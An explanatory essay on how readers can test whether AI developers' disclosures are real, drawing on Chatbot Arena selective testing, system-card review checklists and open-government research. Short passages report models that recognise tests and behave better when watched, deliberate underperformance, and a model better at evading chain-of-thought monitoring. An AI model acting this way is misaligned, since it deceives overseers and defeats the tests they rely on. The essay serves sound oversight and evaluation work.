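The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds little to the consequences of making a false or empty statement. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Signing was as easy for a company that did not intend to comply as for one that did, so readers cannot use the signatures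 to tell them apart.

The signatories would risk more by breaking the accord if they set dates, stated what the auditor will examine and published the results, much as Wang and colleagues recommend for voluntary commitments. An audit would also reveal more if the auditor were more independent. A company could go further on its own by describing its compliance in a filing to investors, who could then sue if the description was false.

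## How selective reporting is found in a document

A firm can run a test ten times and accurately report only the best result, so laws against false statements offer readers little protection. Readers can still estimate how much this selection could have improved the result and look for the gaps it leaves in the document.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose a model really refuses 90% of dangerous requests. On a test of 100 requests, the measured rate will vary by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best run, the published rate will be 94.6% on average. The model will then seem to comply with about half as many dangerous requests as it really does.

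In general,

expected best result = true average + c × standard deviation

where c depends only on the number of attempts, n. If φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single attempt falls below x, then c = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx. For ten attempts it is about 1.54.

| Attempts | c | Refusal rate that readers see, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
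| 2 | 0.56 | 91.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 93.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94.6% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 96.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 97.5% |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few repeats, so a firm can mislead people without making hundreds of attempts. Using four times as many requests in a test halves the standard deviation and therefore the inflation. A reader who knows the number of attempts and the standard deviation can subtract the expected inflation from the reported result. Without those figures, the remedy is to run the test again, because the new result won't depend on the luck that got the old one selected.

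For dangerous capabilities, readers should want the best result from many attempts. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 20% of attempts, someone who can try ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that reports only the 20% makes the model look safer than it is. Readers should therefore work out which choice of figure would have made the developer look better before they suspect selective reporting.

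### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard for AI models. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these contests. It found that the operator let some companies privately test several unreleased variants of a model and publish a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. No academic laboratory tested any in that period.

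Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they entered their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The difference between the identical copies is unremarkable. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and if those are the usual 95% margins, two copies of the same model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company can exploit this kind of luck, because the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

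Arena rejected much of the study, replying that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the amount of variation themselves. That objection is fair, since the gain is proportional to the variation. The study is also inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

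Arena estimates that a company gains about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The formula above gives the same gain if each score has a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly half the noise in the researchers' experiment. So the two sides disagree mainly about the size of the effect.

New votes remove only the part of the winning variant's lead that came from luck. If the 27 variants really differ, the winner may be the one that Arena's voters like best, and it will keep its lead. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but that defence works only if the company releases the variant that won. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena's operator said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been a version customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta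 should have made this clearer.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena's later rules show which criticisms it acted on. The 30 April version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), compares with the researchers' five recommendations as follows.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
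|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Companies still receive private results privately, but cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun |
| Set a public limit on the number of variants | Companies may test several, within the system's capacity, and the policy gives no number |
| Remove proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters more fairly | Usually equal chances, with adjustments such as more exposure for new and leading models |
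| List the models removed | A public list |

When Arena has tested a model before its release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score listed before its model's official release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules deal with lucky scores and swapped models, but readers still can't find out how many variants a company tried and discarded.

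### Disclosing the harmless parts

A firm can also select what it reports on. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, devised a measure of this for companies' environmental reports:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of total harm those indicators cover

Suppose a factory has ten relevant indicators, such as emissions of particular pollutants, and discloses seven of them. If those seven account for 30% of its environmental harm, its score is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If they account for 90%, its score is −0.20, because it has disclosed the indicators that account for the most harm. In an extreme example, a company discloses 99 of 100 indicators but leaves out one that accounts for 10,000 times as much harm as any other. It appears to have disclosed nearly everything and scores 0.98.

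The research firm Trucost, rather than the company, drew up the list of relevant indicators from public pollution registers, based on the industries in which each company earned its revenue. Trucost estimated the company's emissions from industry averages and multiplied them by a price for the damage, for example $31 per ton of greenhouse gas. It counted only worldwide figures, so a company that admitted releasing arsenic without stating how much got no credit.

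This method has two weaknesses. A company that is much cleaner than its industry gets the wrong weights, because they are not estimated from its own emissions. A company that discloses nothing scores 0, the same as one that discloses everything. In an earlier working paper, Marquis and Toffel repeated the analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing and got nearly the same results.

A study of 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007 found that the worst polluters reported less selectively than other companies, although they had the most to hide. The difference was greatest in countries where companies faced more scrutiny and were more exposed to international norms. The researchers argue that heavy polluters expect activists and journalists to check their reports and fear the damage of getting caught. The study was observational, so it can't prove that scrutiny caused the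 difference, but it gives readers a reason to look most closely at companies that get little outside scrutiny.

A system card would be difficult to score this way because nobody has agreed prices for the harm that AI might do. Suppose a card covers seven of ten risk areas. A reader who thinks the three missing areas hold 70% of the possible harm gives it 0.40, while a reader who puts them at 20% gives it −0.10. Readers should therefore write down their weights before they see which areas the developer left out. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) publish weights for AI documentation, but they award points for covering a topic in detail, whether or not the evidence supports the developer's claim.

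Software can check far more documents for selective reporting than people could read. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke trained a language model, ClimateBert, to sort sentences about climate risk by topic. They applied it to reports from companies that had endorsed the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. These cover governance, risk management, strategy, and metrics and targets. The companies wrote mostly about governance and risk management, where they could describe committees and procedures, and less about the other two areas, where investors would learn how exposed the companies were. The researchers concluded that the endorsements were mostly cheap talk, that the companies had cherry-picked less important information, and that reporting should be compulsory.

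The pattern identified using ClimateBert holds across many companies, but it is weaker evidence about any one of them. A company that writes little about its exposure may be hiding it or may never have assessed it, and the software cannot distinguish between the two.

### Seven things to find in a system card

A system card may contain hundreds of results, and few readers can check them all. It is more practical to pick one safety claim and follow it back to its evidence:

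1. **The claim.** Put the developer's conclusion into one sentence, for example that the model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons.
2. **The threshold.** Find the level of capability at which the developer would conclude otherwise. It is often in the safety framework.
3. **The test.** Find out what the questions were like, how many there were and how the developer scored the answers.
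4. **The version.** Check whether the developer tested the model it released, and whether the safeguards were on or off.
5. **The effort.** Find out how hard the testers tried to bring out the capability, including the time, tools and number of attempts they allowed.
6. **The human baseline.** See how well people do on the same test, and how expert those people were.
7. **The result that would have changed the conclusion.** See whether the developer named one, and whether it did so before running the test.

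These steps overlap heavily with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out its 28 criteria, which were developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer may leave out details that would help an attacker, but it must show them to an independent third party and include a statement from that party in its report.

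Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report described fully how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, gave an example question, or specified a result that would have overturned its conclusions. Newer reports may be better, and these three items are the most useful to check first.

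The comparison also shows how a missing detail can change what a result means. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. One of these comparisons was biased toward the model because the humans had taken a harder version of the test.

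The choice of test format hid o3's improvement over the older o1. OpenAI used a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended asking for all the correct answers, which is much harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format gave readers the wrong impression, but OpenAI probably did not choose it to hide the gain, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

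Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning, so they could not judge how worrying a high score would be. Publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped a lot.

Smaller developers often make no claims precise enough for readers to follow. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About three-quarters had safety-related fields in their documentation, but these sections often relied on general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, with no description of how this had been tested. More popular models did not have better documentation.

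STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could describe a weak test perfectly and satisfy most of the criteria, so a high score alone doesn't separate a genuine disclosure from a performed one. It is better evidence if the developer states in advance which result would change its conclusion, because that makes a bad result harder to explain away.

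### Two claims from 2026

In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic claims that internal use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. The claim includes a threshold, a factor of two, so readers know which result would have changed it. They should then look for the method, because the estimate depends on how Anthropic converts staff productivity into research pace. Anthropic also reported a fourfold productivity gain for staff using Mythos Preview. Both claims can be right, because faster staff may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

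The version matters because METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, possibly as high as 3-fold, was for a different internal model. Effort means how far the staff had reorganised their work around the new model, since a team that has had it for a week will gain less than one that has had it for months. The human baseline is how fast the company would work without AI, which it has to estimate because its staff no longer work that way. Because so much of this is estimated and the outside figure is so close to two, a reader should conclude that Anthropic was near the threshold and not put much weight on which side of it the company placed itself.

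OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring on some tests. Readers should look for how many tests were run in total and what the others showed.

This claim compares two models but gives no threshold. A newer model that escapes the monitor twice as often as the older one could have gone from 1% of attempts to 2%, where monitoring still works, or from 30% to 60%, where it doesn't. Readers need the actual rates and the rate at which OpenAI would stop relying on monitoring. They also need to know whether the testers only asked the model to hide its reasoning or let it practise, because a model with no practice may show less than it can do. Readers can easily overlook which model was tested, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol alongside Astra, and a result for one may not hold for the other. A useful human baseline would be how often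 a person reading the same reasoning catches what the automatic monitor misses.

Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI was admitting a small decline or the failure of a safeguard.

### Models that recognise tests

A developer can complete all seven steps honestly and still mislead its readers if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests in five. The developer will measure a rate of about 1%, and running more tests will only make that estimate more precise.

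The effect on a perfect result is larger still. If the model couldn't recognise tests, a real rate of 5% would produce 100 clean tests only 0.6% of the time, so a clean record would almost rule that rate out. If it recognises four tests in five, the same rate will produce a clean record 37% of the time.

Redwood Research argues that developers' assessments of alignment are less reliable than their system cards and risk reports make them appear. It considers current tests for covert capabilities weak because models probably recognise them, testers may not have brought out everything the models can do, and a model could deliberately underperform. Developers cannot easily measure how often models recognise tests. Anthropic counts how often a model voices suspicion that it is being tested, but this count is a minimum because a model may notice without mentioning it.

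The developer in this case is open but mistaken, and its report shows no sign of selection because the developer left nothing out. Readers can look for a comparison between the model's behaviour in tests and in monitored everyday use. If the model behaves much better in tests, the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Whether system cards will get worse

According to an argument that circulated in 2026, system cards will get worse by default. Developers will have AI systems do more of the writing. The danger is greatest when an AI's drafts are barely passable, because people won't rely on an AI that writes obviously badly and can safely rely on one that writes well. Developers may also run more tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the one they release. As AI development speeds up, outsiders will have less time to check each card, and more of the evidence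 will be secret.

The main worry in this argument is that developers will have more reason to mislead as models become more dangerous. A card that describes a more dangerous model as safe is further from the truth. Governments will also be more willing to intervene, so an honest card could harm the developer more. The developer may also want to reassure its own employees.

Some pressures work in the other direction. AI systems could repeat experiments and read far more test transcripts than people can, developers may take more care because more depends on the cards, and outsiders will have more reason to check them. The argument includes no measurements that show which pressures will be stronger. One way to find out would be to apply the same STREAM criteria to each developer's cards every year.

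Outside scrutiny is worthwhile whether a disclosure is good or poor. Reviewers should check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, look for other explanations of the results, and ask the people who designed a test what they think of how the developer used it. When a developer relies on private results, reviewers should press it to show them to a trusted outsider or be sceptical of the claim.

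Another part of the argument is that this scrutiny can backfire, because some companies will choose silence if a flawed card brings them more criticism than no card. Critics should therefore ask the company's rivals the same question. If one developer admits a mistake in training, a reviewer can criticise it and also name the competitors that have not said whether they made it, which puts pressure on them as well.

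### Beyond the page

Suppose one developer ran a test once and its model refused 95% of requests, while another ran it ten times and published its best run, also 95%. Their pages can be identical. A reader can ask for the number of runs, but if the second developer leaves it out, the reader can't tell from the document that the other nine runs exist. The reader also can't tell whether a developer planned other tests and cancelled them because it expected bad results.

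The developer can make omissions visible by giving an outsider its list of planned tests before testing begins, along with the number of runs and the result that would change its conclusion. Readers can then compare the list with the finished card. Without a list, they need the test records or have to run the tests themselves.

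## How researchers test whether a government's openness is real

Readers who lack a developer's test records can ask for them, and researchers on open government have studied what public bodies do when outsiders ask. These researchers have also tested openness using methods that don't need the public body's cooperation. Governments make good subjects because researchers can compare thousands of similar councils and agencies or run experiments on them, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models.

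### Publishing a lot and revealing little

In 2006 the public finance scholar David Heald distinguished nominal transparency from effective transparency. A city that posts every invoice it pays is nominally transparent, but it is effectively transparent only if somebody has the time and skill to read the invoices and can use what they find. Heald called the gap between the two the "transparency illusion", because a government can look more open every year without outsiders understanding it any better.

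A year later, the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguished opaque from clear transparency. Transparency is opaque if the information a body publishes does not reveal how it behaves in practice, or turns out to be unreliable. Clear transparency means reliable information about performance, including which officials are responsible and where the money goes. Fox added that even clear transparency does not guarantee that wrongdoers will face a penalty.

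Harlan Yu and David Robinson (2012) objected to the phrase "open government" because people had begun to use it both for governments that publish convenient data and for governments that answer for their conduct. The Hungarian cities of Budapest and Szeged published public transport timetables that Google Maps could read. This helped passengers, but it had no bearing on whether Hungary's government was accountable.

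An AI developer can fall short in each of these ways. It is only nominally transparent if its system card is too long for anyone to check. It is opaque in Fox's sense if it describes its safety committee but not what the committee decided. And it can publish excellent documentation for programmers without becoming more accountable. But all three distinctions concern what outsiders learn, and a sincere organisation can also publish reports that nobody understands.

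### Why officials perform

The political scientist Iza Ding studied officials through fieldwork as a participant observer in a Chinese city's environmental protection bureau. In *Performative Governance* (2020), she defined the term as the theatrical use of language, symbols and gestures to give citizens an impression of good governance. Residents were angry about pollution, but the bureau had little power over the biggest polluters. Its staff answered complaints attentively and went out on inspections even when they could not solve the problem.

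Ding explains this behaviour by two conditions, the state's capacity to deliver and the amount of public scrutiny:

| | Little scrutiny | Strong scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capacity** | Inert: officials do little | Performative: officials act out a response |
| **High capacity** | Paternalistic: officials deliver what they think people need | Substantive: officials deliver what people demand |

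On this account, officials perform when the public demands something they cannot provide, not necessarily because they are unusually dishonest. A study of one bureau can't show how general this pattern is, but the explanation predicts where else to look for it. AI developers face strong scrutiny over risks that nobody yet knows how to measure well, so Ding's table would classify their behaviour on those risks as performative. An organisation can avoid performing by admitting what it cannot do, as Evan Hubinger did when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

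### Asking for something the body did not choose to publish

A body that controls its own disclosures can prepare them more easily than it can prepare for an unexpected question. Worthy, John and Vannoni (2017), in *Transparency at the parish pump*, put such a question to English parish councils, the lowest tier of local government. On 2 June 2015 they emailed 4,312 councils in 19 counties, asking each to send its organisation chart, meaning a list of councillors and their responsibilities, and to make the chart public.

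Half of the councils, chosen at random, received a formal request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives public bodies 20 working days to answer. The other half received an informal request stating that it was not made under the Act. Councils that shared a clerk got the same version. The researchers counted replies for two months and graded how each council responded. The lowest grade was for no reply, the middle grades were for a vague answer or a link, and the highest was for sending the chart and saying that the council had published it or would do so.

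Of the councils that received the legal request, 20.62% replied, compared with 9.21% of those asked informally. The legal request did better at every grade. Its relative advantage was greater for publishing the chart, which the law did not require, than for supplying it. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 and also found that legal requests made public bodies more responsive, according to the entry *Transparency at the Parish Pump* in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

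The legal right roughly doubled the response rate, but almost four councils in five still did not reply. They were probably not hiding their lists of councillors. Many parish clerks work part-time, some of the emails probably went to junk folders, and the researchers sent no reminder, so silence is weak evidence. Suppose these response rates are typical of bodies with nothing to hide, and bodies with something to hide never reply. Silence after a legal request would then lower a reader's belief that a body is open from 50% to 44%, and silence after an informal request would lower it only to 48%.

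Worthy and colleagues also checked what each council already had on its website. Only 16% posted the publication scheme that the law requires, and 58% posted minutes of meetings. Councils that had published more beforehand were not noticeably more likely to answer questions. Website contents are a crude measure of openness, but the result is a reason not to assume that a body that publishes a lot will also respond when asked.

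Releasing an organisation chart embarrasses nobody, so the experiment measured responsiveness more than candour. Lewis and Wood (2012) came closer to testing candour by sending 132 American federal agencies one harmless question and one potentially sensitive one. The more politicised agencies were less responsive. Pairing the questions also helps to distinguish understaffing from image management. An understaffed agency should neglect both questions about equally, while one managing its image should answer the harmless question and stall on the sensitive one.

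### Checking the date against the news

An organisation can also disclose everything but do so on a day when few people are paying attention. On 11 September 2001, the British government adviser Jo Moore suggested in a memo that it was a very good day to release anything the government wanted to bury. Djourelova and Durante (2022), in *Media attention and strategic timing in politics*, tested whether American presidents time their executive orders this way. These orders direct the government without a vote in Congress, and the president decides when to sign them.

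Djourelova and Durante collected every executive order from 1979 to 2016 and the contents of the main television networks' evening news. For each day they measured "news pressure", the total airtime of the top three stories, excluding any about executive orders. In the 2020 version of their paper, they reported that presidents were more likely to sign orders the day before news pressure was high. Five more minutes of news pressure the next day was associated with a rise from 10% to 12.3% in the chance that the president signed at least one order. The next day's news matters because it carries the reactions of critics in Congress.

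A correlation like this could have an innocent cause, such as a political calendar that makes both orders and big stories more common in some weeks. Several comparisons make that less likely:

- The pattern appeared only when the opposing party controlled Congress, which is when news coverage of an order tended to lower the president's approval rating.
- It came from orders on subjects where president and Congress disagreed, and routine or ceremonial orders did not follow it.
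- It held for predictable news, such as sports and campaign events, but not for surprises. Earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings filled the news without any rise in signings.

An innocent explanation would have to account for all of these differences. But the effect is small and comes from nearly four decades of data. It supports the claim that presidents sometimes hide orders behind other news, though it is very weak evidence about any particular order signed before a busy day.

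### Comparing official figures with an independent measure

A government that wants to look successful can exaggerate the economic growth figures it publishes. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared these figures with satellite measurements of each country's brightness at night. Night lights increase with economic activity, and a statistics office cannot alter the satellite data.

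Researchers can use this method without knowing a country's true growth. Suppose a 10% increase in night-time light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4.05% more in autocracies. If light tracks real activity equally well in both, autocracies are reporting 1.35 times the growth that democracies would report for the same activity. These figures are invented, but their ratio matches the main estimate that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, gives the example of true growth of 2% reported as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that had grown by 49% over twenty years would appear to have grown by 70%. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

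This method is weakest in assuming that light tracks activity equally well everywhere. An autocracy might have a different mix of industries, or might light its streets differently. Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, and found that the gap widened when governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. His most persuasive evidence is a pattern that different street lighting would not produce. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, an interview, he says that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can validate, such as international trade, which trading partners also record. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, for which no third party has matching figures.

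Someone who checked only the trade figures would therefore have concluded that these governments were honest, much as the Germans trusted Garbo because the reports they could check were accurate.

### Looking for consequences

If openness is real, something should happen when a disclosure reveals a problem. *Testing Transparency* (Daniels, Buntaine and Bangerter, 2020) reports two randomised trials of this idea around Bwindi Impenetrable National Park in Uganda. The park shares tourist fees with 91 poor villages nearby to pay for projects such as goats, roads and water tanks. The money passes through district and subcounty governments, and some of it disappears. Residents had no way to know how much their village should have received.

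The park's managers wanted to change that and agreed to let the researchers choose at random which villages got information. About half the villages received messages about the projects. The rest received health advice from a local hospital, so that any difference between the two groups could not be due merely to being contacted.

In one trial, residents received text messages for eight months about how to take part in planning meetings and why it was worthwhile. Attendance did not rise. Recipients were slightly less likely to feel that they could take part effectively, and the drop was among women, poorer people and those who could not read. When the researchers telephoned some who felt shut out, several complained that local leaders made the decisions and kept the benefits. The messages may have reminded them of this grievance.

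The other trial tested accountability. Residents of some villages learned which project the park had approved for their village, how much money it had sent, and how to complain. Every two weeks the researchers asked them about progress and compiled the answers into reports. The park's chief warden certified the reports, and his staff delivered them by hand to the officials in charge of each district. When the researchers inspected the projects, they found that villages with the information had finished no more of them than the other villages, and their residents were no more satisfied. Each of the district officials said he had never seen the reports.

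Interviews turned up three cases that didn't appear in the statistics. In one village, a subcounty chief offered residents cash worth a fifth of the money meant for their goats. They complained, and the district suspended him and later transferred him. Elsewhere, residents who were offered two-thirds of their money asked about the rest, and the district dismissed the chief responsible. In the third village, residents reported that a contractor was building the wrong project, and he fled during the investigation. The information made these complaints possible, but three cases chosen afterward can't show how often it had such effects.

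Other experiments found larger effects. Daniels and colleagues describe an earlier trial in Uganda where report cards on health clinics, combined with community monitoring, cut child deaths by 33%. The difference may be partly due to how many people the information reached. The messages at Bwindi went to about 7.5% of households in the first trial and 15% in the second. Participation was higher in villages where more people received them, although the researchers found this only after the planned analysis.

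### Weak institutions and poor capacity

A lack of consequences may reflect weak institutions rather than an insincere publisher. Daniels and colleagues compare transparency to grease, which does little for a machine with missing parts. The consequence test, applied mechanically, would unfairly label the openness at Bwindi a performance, even though the park's managers proposed the transparency themselves, accepted an experiment that might embarrass them, and pressed district officials to act. The failure came later, among officials who blamed one another and were also dealing with poverty and disease.

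The same objection applies to unanswered requests, since a parish clerk with a few paid hours a week may not have time to answer them. It is much weaker against the evidence on timing and growth figures. A shortage of staff doesn't explain why a president signs controversial orders before predictable busy days, and a merely incompetent statistics office should make errors in both directions and in every part of its accounts.

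Ding's explanation complicates the objection because low capacity is one of the two conditions that lead officials to perform, so officials can be both unable to deliver and performing. Readers can separate an honest failure from a performed response by looking at what the body said about its limits. For example, a bureau with no power to close a factory can tell residents so, or it can hide this weakness by sending inspectors for show. At Bwindi, district officials claimed they never saw reports that were delivered by hand, which could be the result of a chaotic office or a convenient excuse. Asking for the office's log of incoming mail might help to decide which.

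### The form that AI vendors fill in

American cities and states have tried asking AI companies a fixed set of questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, created a FactSheet with 23 open questions about an AI product's design, data, testing and intended use. Companies that want to sell to members fill it in, usually for publication. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the 39 forms completed by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. The researchers partnered with the coalition's leadership, which makes their unflattering results more credible.

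Two of the researchers graded the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top grade. Twenty-two forms got the lowest grade on training data. One vendor said it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another said it had used "tens of thousands of images". More than half of the forms (21) contained no performance results. Some vendors left the question about responsible AI blank or supplied a broken link.

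Eighteen of the 21 forms without results mentioned a measure of performance, such as accuracy, but gave no number. A vendor that names a measure shows it knows what to test, so its lack of results is a little less likely to be innocent. Other vendors answered the question about performance with figures for the customer's savings, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time spent writing reports. These figures may be true and useful to a buyer, but they don't show how often the reports are wrong. None of the vendors that published test results had used a public dataset, so outsiders could not repeat the tests.

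The interviews suggest why the forms looked like this. Many vendors saw the FactSheet as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also worried about lawsuits and competitors. Some buyers wanted evidence for judging quality, but others cared little about technical detail, and the coalition mostly checked the forms for completeness rather than accuracy. Limited capacity also explains part of the result, since a small company that builds its product on someone else's model may not know what data that model was trained on. This is a weaker excuse for performance, which the company can measure itself.

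Kuehnert and colleagues don't conclude that the form is useless. Buyers can follow up on a vague answer, and an official described a vendor that answered more freely because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. If a vendor says it manages bias through human review, the buyer can ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the system. The reply will usually be more informative than the form, because the vendor has had less time to polish it and the buyer can refuse to sign.

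### Three gaps in data-transparency rules

Governments have also begun to require disclosure about AI training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their datasets, and the EU AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in such policies, each a gap between lawmakers' aims and the policy's results.

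The **specification gap** is the gap between a rule's purpose and the information it requires. Suppose a writer wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her medical blog. She couldn't find out from a summary stating that the data includes personal information. She needs what the researchers call membership access, which means submitting a document and learning whether it is in the dataset. Other purposes may require samples of the data or all of it.

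The **enforcement gap** is the gap between what a rule requires and what anyone can check. Questioning a finished model reveals little about its training data, because a model can memorise a text without repeating it. No one can learn from the model whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. Outsiders may be able to confirm that a developer used the data it listed, but finding unlisted data is much harder unless they already know what to look for.

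The **impact gap** is the gap between disclosure and any resulting change in what developers do or what the public understands. Daniels and colleagues found this gap in Uganda, where residents received accurate information but the projects did not improve.

A developer could comply fully with a badly specified law and still tell the public nothing new. The legislators would then be at fault, much as the districts were largely at fault at Bwindi. But the developer would have less of an excuse if it had lobbied for the vague wording, or if it knew what readers needed and supplied only the legal minimum.

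### Running the tests on an AI developer

Anyone can run part of each test today, but some versions need a legal right to information or the developer's cooperation.

| Test | Open to anyone now | Needs a right or special access |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asking the developer, or asking a public body for what the developer sent it | Obliging the developer to answer |
| Timing | Comparing publication dates with the news | Learning when the developer knew |
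| Independent measure | Testing a released model | Checking training data and models used only internally |
| Consequences | Watching for changes in products and policies | Confirming that the disclosure caused them |

The lack of a legal right to information weakens the request test most. Freedom of information laws generally cover public bodies, not private companies. The European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, but members of the public cannot. European data protection law lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them, which is only a small part of what a reader of a system card would want to know.

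Outsiders can sometimes get information about a company from public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department that must answer freedom of information requests, and American cities hold the documents that vendors sent them. Exemptions for trade secrets and national security will block many requests. Even without a legal right to information, a researcher could send every major developer the same two questions, one harmless and one awkward, and publish the replies. Failure to reply would be harder to excuse from a developer than from a parish clerk, because developers have staff to answer mail.

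The timing test requires only publication dates, but a large number of them. Suppose a developer that ignores the news would publish 20% of its documents on the busiest fifth of news days. If one that hides bad news raised that share by 23%, the relative increase in the study of presidents, it would publish 24.6% on those days. With 40 documents, about ten would fall on busy days instead of eight, a difference that could easily happen by chance. A researcher would need around 300 documents before the expected difference reached two standard deviations.

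The choice of documents also matters. A system card normally comes out with its model, but developers have more freedom over when they publish incident reports, corrections and weaker versions of their safety policies. A researcher should compare the timing of those documents with the timing of the same company's good news, and separate events the company could foresee, such as a rival's announced launch, from those it could not.

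Independent measurement works best for released models, because outsiders can rerun public tests and try their own. As with the growth figures, the most useful claims to check are those the developer did not expect anyone to check. If its published scores match outside results on familiar tests but look too good on unfamiliar ones, it may have reported selectively or tuned the model to the familiar tests. Claims about training data or productivity inside the company have no independent measure comparable to night lights, so checking them requires inside access or leaked records.

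Readers can check whether a disclosure had consequences by comparing what a developer reported with what it did next. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it cited doubts about whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The public has only Anthropic's word that the doubts led to the protections, and a company might have planned the protections first and then presented the doubts as the cause. Dated internal records could show which came first. When a worrying finding leads to no change, readers can ask what the developer could have done about it, and whether it admitted that it did not know how to fix the problem.

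## How inspectors check a declaration

Some claims can only be checked from inside an organisation, and nuclear inspectors have long done this where the host has secrets to protect. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states that promise not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then compare the declaration with what they find. In South Africa, they dealt with a government that had secretly built and dismantled six atomic bombs, and that cooperated for more than a year before admitting to the bombs.

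### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if the state has what it lists, and complete if it lists everything it should. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a conversation recorded by PNNL, an American government laboratory, former IAEA staff describe how they settled on the two words in the office of Hans Blix, then head of the agency. They had debated whether correctness implied completeness and decided that it didn't.

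Suppose a state declares 400 drums of uranium at three sites. To check correctness, inspectors visit the sites, count the drums and test some of them. They work from the state's list and know when they have finished. To check completeness, they have to look for undeclared drums, which could be anywhere in the country, and failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

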